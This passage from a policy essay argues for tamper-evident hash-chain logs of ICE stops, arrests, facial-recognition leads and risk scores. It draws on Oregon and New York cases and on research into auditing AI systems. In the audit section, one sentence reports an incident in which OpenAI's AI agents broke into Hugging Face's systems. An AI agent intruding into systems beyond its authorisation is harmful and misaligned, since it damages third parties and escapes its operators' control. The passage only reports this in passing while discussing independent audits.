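- d₂ = H(entry 2 and d₁)
- d₃ = H(entry 3 and d₂)

The three versions of Selvin Mejia-Diaz's arrest narrative could form such a chain. The digests here are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Author and content | Previous digest | Its own digest |
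|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arresting agent: people ran into a residential area, and he approached Mejia-Diaz for a consensual encounter | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Supervisor: Mejia-Diaz ran from the Home Depot parking lot | 7c1e | b840 |
| 3 | ICE officer: final I-213 | b840 | 2f96 |

If someone later replaces entry 1 with a version that begins in the parking lot, its digest becomes e05a. Entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so the two digests no longer match. To hide the change, the person would also have to recalculate entries 2 and 3, and the last digest would no longer be 2f96.

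A hash chain exposes tampering only if someone outside the agency already has its latest digest. If ICE keeps the only copy, an administrator can rebuild the whole chain without leaving a trace. ICE would need to send the latest digest to an outside body at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. This carries little risk because the digest reveals nothing about the case. Someone could still change a new entry undetected before the next digest is sent.

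The chain would have preserved the first version of the narrative and put the supervisor's name on the second. It would still have let the supervisor rewrite the narrative, as it should, because supervisors sometimes correct real mistakes. The government produced the agent's draft on March 6, 2026, more than seven months after the raid. With a chain, the plaintiffs could have received all three versions with the original forms.

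It would also have caught a simpler error. On July 24, 2025, ICE emailed Border Patrol an outdated form for the man under the bridge. Anyone who compared that form with the chain would have seen two later versions.

A chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. J.G., the Oregon officer who wrote that he had identified a passenger by name before stopping the car, would have produced a false entry with a valid digest. It took his own testimony to expose the lie. In another case it might take video, a witness who does not work with the officer, or a record the officer cannot edit, such as the log of the plate search. Requiring an entry before the stop would also have made the lie harder to tell, because J.G. did not yet know the passenger's name.

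A chain also cannot show that an entry was never made. Outsiders have to find missing entries by comparing the log with other sources, such as body-camera files, booking records or the number of vehicles sent out that day.

### The Woodburn stop with a full record

The Woodburn testimony gives a good idea of what the proposed log would have contained.

| Record | Probable content | What Judge Kasubhai could have decided from it |
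|---|---|---|
| The lead | The Portland office's ELITE search, with the names typed or the shape drawn | Whether the team was looking for a person or a place |
| Reason before the stop | The van's plate and a registered owner on a target list, with the driver unidentified | Whether suspicion of the owner justified the stop |
| Face scans | Two searches that returned two different names | Whether the officers knew whom they were arresting |
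| Arrest narrative | No warrant, and perhaps nothing about M-J-M-A-'s home, work or family | Whether officers had grounds to think she would escape |
| Custody moves | Departure for Tacoma eight minutes after her lawyers filed the petition | Whether the Oregon court kept the case |

The log entry made before the stop might have mattered most. If nobody had logged the suspicion of smuggling or trafficking that the team later claimed, Kasubhai would have had strong grounds to reject that claim immediately. The closest thing to such an entry was the officers' "target rich" group text.

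A usable log would mainly have sped up the case. The docket summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows how long the evidence took to arrive. Kasubhai held a scheduling conference the morning after the arrest and gave the government until November 15 to answer requests for documents. On November 18, M-J-M-A-'s lawyers told him that the answers were incomplete. He scheduled the officers' testimony for December 2, and on December 5 he wrote that he was inclined to grant the petition at least in part.

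The government could have attached a complete log to its November 3 response to the request for a temporary restraining order. Kasubhai could then probably have judged the stop and the arrest at the hearing the next day, a month earlier than he did. The government might still have argued that papers issued after the arrest justified holding her, but that argument would have been about the law rather than about what happened.

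The month would have made little practical difference to M-J-M-A-, since ICE had already released her. It could have mattered a great deal to the more than 30 other people her lawyers say authorities arrested, especially those without lawyers of their own.

A court would have needed records of many stops, not just one, to determine how often ELITE's leads are wrong or whether officers across Oregon were skipping the assessment of escape risk.

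### What thousands of records revealed in New York

The best example of what such data can add comes from ICE's Risk Classification Assessment, which since 2013 has helped officers decide whether to hold someone after an arrest while a deportation case continues. The program uses database records and the person's answers in an interview to check for special vulnerabilities, such as serious illness or pregnancy, and for grounds that make detention mandatory. It then rates the person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high.

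The tool originally made one of four recommendations: detain without bond, detain with a bond amount, release, or let a supervisor decide. An officer agreed or gave reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor made the final decision. Immigrant advocates hoped it would reduce detention by making officers justify holding people who posed little risk.

Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, found that ICE changed the tool in two steps. In February 2015, under President Obama, the tool stopped recommending bond. In June 2017, under President Trump, it stopped recommending release, even for people with the lowest scores, which left "detain without bond" as its only substantive recommendation. Changes to the scoring had also given less weight to family and community ties and more to facts such as the date of entry.

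The public learned this from ICE's own data. The New York Civil Liberties Union requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and had to sue to get them, according to its *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. Koulish and Evans analyzed 33,413 cases from the New York field office between 2013 and 2019. By 2019, ICE was detaining without bond about 85 percent of the people it had identified as having a special vulnerability, although that figure includes people whose detention was mandatory.

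A lawyer with one client's file could not have discovered the policy. The file would contain a score, a recommendation to detain and two signatures, just as it would if the officers had considered the case carefully. The Intercept (2020) reported that, according to the lawsuit that followed, immigration judges later released about 40 percent of the people ICE had detained. If ICE had released people at that rate, the chance that ten randomly chosen files would all show detention would have been 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. The comparison is rough because ICE and the judges did not see the same people or the same evidence, but it suggests that even a small sample would have raised suspicion.

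Override rates alone can be a misleading measure of human oversight. Caputo suggests monitoring them because an official who never overrules a system may not be exercising judgment. The New York office departed from the tool's recommendation in less than 1 percent of cases after 2017. But Koulish and Evans found that officers there began rejecting recommendations to release people in February 2017, four months before ICE changed the tool. Their near-perfect agreement afterward came partly from ICE adjusting the software to match what officers were already doing. An auditor who looked only at the later override rate would have blamed the officers for deferring to a machine, but the version history shows that the influence ran largely from the officers to the software.

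The Bronx Defenders, a public defender organization, and the NYCLU sued in February 2020 in *Velesaca v. Decker*, arguing that the law requires an individual decision for each person eligible for release. A federal judge ordered ICE to abandon the "No-Release Policy," according to UCLA COVID Behind Bars' *Velesaca v. Decker*. The ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* reports that an ICE official then disclosed that the agency was still using the altered tool.

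In a March 2022 settlement, ICE agreed to consider release in every covered case, have officers document each assessment, and report regularly to the plaintiffs' lawyers. Those reports revealed another breach. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the New York office detained people in 99.8 percent of cases between January 2024 and February 2025, releasing one person and offering bond to nobody. If that one release was 0.2 percent of cases, there were only about 500.

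On August 7, 2025, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ordered ICE to comply. He noted in his order that only 0.8 percent of cases since the settlement had ended in release and 0.4 percent in a bond offer, City Limits reported. The data had now proved the practice to a judge twice, but five years of litigation had not increased the release rate, which was under 2 percent between June 2017 and September 2019.

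ICE has since greatly reduced the tool's role. Under the July 2025 memo that set out its no-bond policy, ICE can release people who entered without admission only on parole, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. For them, a low risk score no longer matters. The assessment could still affect others, such as people who overstayed visas, but it is unclear how ICE uses it now. Many judges have rejected the policy, as a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2026) pointed out. If the Supreme Court does the same, lawyers will need to find out whether the tool can again recommend release.

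### Who should hold the log, and who should test it

ICE and its contractors have to hold the full log because they create it, but others should be able to check it too. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organizations rarely share the results.

The DHS inspector general could hold the outside copies of the digests and check random arrests against the log. But Inspector General Joseph Cuffari refused to examine the detainee locator, which shows the risk of relying on one office, so a court clerk could hold a second set of digests at almost no cost.

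The judge should see the complete record of the arrest, and the detainee's lawyer should see it with other people's names removed. ICE already has to make an initial custody decision within 48 hours of an arrest, so it could assemble the record then and release it as soon as a lawyer appears. The public needs only totals, such as how many stops began with a named person and how many leads turned out to be wrong.

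The resources needed to test the software itself depend on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits while varying the auditor's access to a model's inner workings, number of queries and computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than inside access when the auditor was measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Inside access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had secretly substituted the answer to a different question.

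These two audits used small models trained for the experiment, so the results may not carry over to ELITE. They do suggest that an auditor who wants ELITE's error rate mainly needs thousands of logged leads and their outcomes, while one who suspects the agency of supplying doctored results needs internal access to the system.

The auditor also needs to be free to choose the questions. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and the company could redact their report. An audit of ICE on similar terms would be of little use to a court.

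Judges often defer to an agency's expertise on technical matters. Under Caputo's proposed "deference to audit," they would presume that the technical part of an agency's action was reasonable only if the agency had documented, tested and monitored its AI and obtained independent verification. An agency that skipped these steps would face more skeptical review, which would give agencies a strong incentive to accept better audits. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw that the audit had missed.

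He also proposes that agencies give notice of any model change that significantly affects outcomes and explain its expected effects. Removing the release recommendation from the Risk Classification Assessment would clearly have qualified. New York lawyers might then have learned of the change in June 2017 instead of having to sue for the data.

The proposal fits some uses of AI much better than others. An audit can help show that ELITE's addresses are usually right, but not that officers had reason to stop a particular van. An audit's value also depends heavily on what the auditor measures, since a tool that always recommends detention would do very well on a test of consistency. Courts could reasonably defer to an audit on how a system performs, but they should decide for themselves whether an arrest was legal.

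### Giving a missing record a cost

Agencies have little reason to keep a log that might embarrass them if they face no penalty for losing it. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge generally may presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them, which detainees' lawyers can rarely prove.

In Chicago, Judge Cummings kept the settlement on warrantless arrests in force after finding that ICE had "unilaterally and prematurely" stopped following it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Blasts ICE Noncompliance With Chicago Court Settlement* (2025). In New York, Hellerstein extended monitoring by one day for every day that ICE fails to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. The extension keeps the reports coming, but it is a weak penalty for an agency that has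 ignored years of them, and it does not release anyone from detention.

A consequence tied to the individual case is probably more effective. In May 2025, Judge Pamela Chen of the federal court in Brooklyn ordered ICE to return a transferred detainee to her district within a week, according to Habeas Dockets. Under the *Gonzalez* settlement, ICE must cancel a detainer if the independent reviewer does not approve it. Nobody has to prove bad faith, and the detained person benefits directly.

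Two similar rules would cover most of the gaps in the seven cases:

- If officers logged no reason before a stop, the government could not justify the stop with facts it wrote down later. Thurston applied a version of this rule in Sacramento.
- If ICE failed to log a transfer, the detainee's lawyer could file a habeas petition in the last district the log showed. A judge would only have to check a time stamp. That would avoid the dispute over bad faith in Lopez Belloza's case.

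Both rules should allow for honest failures, such as a network outage that the system itself recorded. The first rule would have little effect in immigration court, where the Supreme Court's *Lopez-Mendoza* decision usually lets a deportation case continue even after an illegal arrest.

### Objections to logging

The government most often objects that disclosure would reveal investigative methods, and sometimes it would. Disclosing a search that returned 40 people might alert the other 39, and a list of filters might help a smuggler avoid notice. But a lawyer does not need the 39 names to see that the officer searched a neighborhood. The judge can read the names in private, and the lawyer can receive only the number. For more sensitive details, courts already use protective orders like the one in the Oregon case. Caputo would protect vendors' trade secrets in the same way, letting a challenger's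 experts examine a system under confidentiality. These arrangements make the log harder to use in other cases, but that is a smaller problem than having no log.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a complete log would be a new database of everyone officers had searched for, including citizens they had no reason to suspect. Officers could mine it for leads, and hackers could steal it. ICE should keep the log apart from its search tools and delete entries about uninvolved people after a fixed period, unless a court or lawyer has asked it to preserve those entries.

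A hash chain can allow deletion with a small design change. If each link covers an entry's digest instead of its text, ICE can erase the text and an auditor can still verify the rest of the chain. Someone could recover an erased license plate by hashing every possible plate until a digest matched, so the system must also mix a long random number into each entry and destroy that number with the text.

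Logging stops would probably take a small share of officers' time. DHS claimed more than 50,000 arrests in August 2026. If officers made five stops for every arrest and spent three minutes logging each stop, logging would take 12,500 hours a month, the work of about 78 full-time officers. By comparison, ICE recently hired more than 12,000 people. Software can record searches, scores and custody moves without anyone typing. Reviewing and redacting records for lawyers would take more work. In Sacramento, the government called a four-day deadline for producing documents extremely burdensome. A single case number would reduce that burden but not remove it.

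Officers may also fill the log with stock phrases, as the Sacramento forms suggest. The software should therefore record as much as possible automatically and ask the officer only for the fact that prompted the stop. Requiring officers to enter that fact before the stop makes some stock phrases useless. The Sacramento forms relied on people running from agents, but nobody had run yet when the agents drove in. An honest entry at that point could have mentioned only day laborers in a parking lot. Thurston held that flight alone would not have been enough to justify a stop anyway. A judge who can see hundreds of entries together can also use repeated phrases as evidence.

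Suspicion sometimes arises within seconds, and an officer cannot type while a car is pulling away. A spoken note on a body camera or radio would be enough. If that is impossible, the officer could make the entry immediately afterward, and the judge would see from the time stamp that it should be read more carefully.

Finally, people who want ICE to stop using these tools worry that a well-kept log makes an unacceptable practice look lawful. The Risk Classification Assessment is good evidence for this. Koulish and Evans note that the United Nations refugee agency reviewed an early version and warned that it could become a "tick-box exercise" that produced only artificial individual assessments. ICE later removed release from the options but kept the form. Deference to audits could make this worse, since a tool that passed one would be harder to challenge.

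The NYCLU could prove what had happened to the assessment only because ICE had kept the data. A ban would need records too. If Congress prohibited face scans by immigration officers, the app's log would be the most direct way to check whether officers had stopped. But logging is a poor substitute for a ban when the search itself causes the harm, as with a face scan of a teenager on a bicycle. A perfect record would help him show that agents had scanned him, but his photograph would still be in the database.
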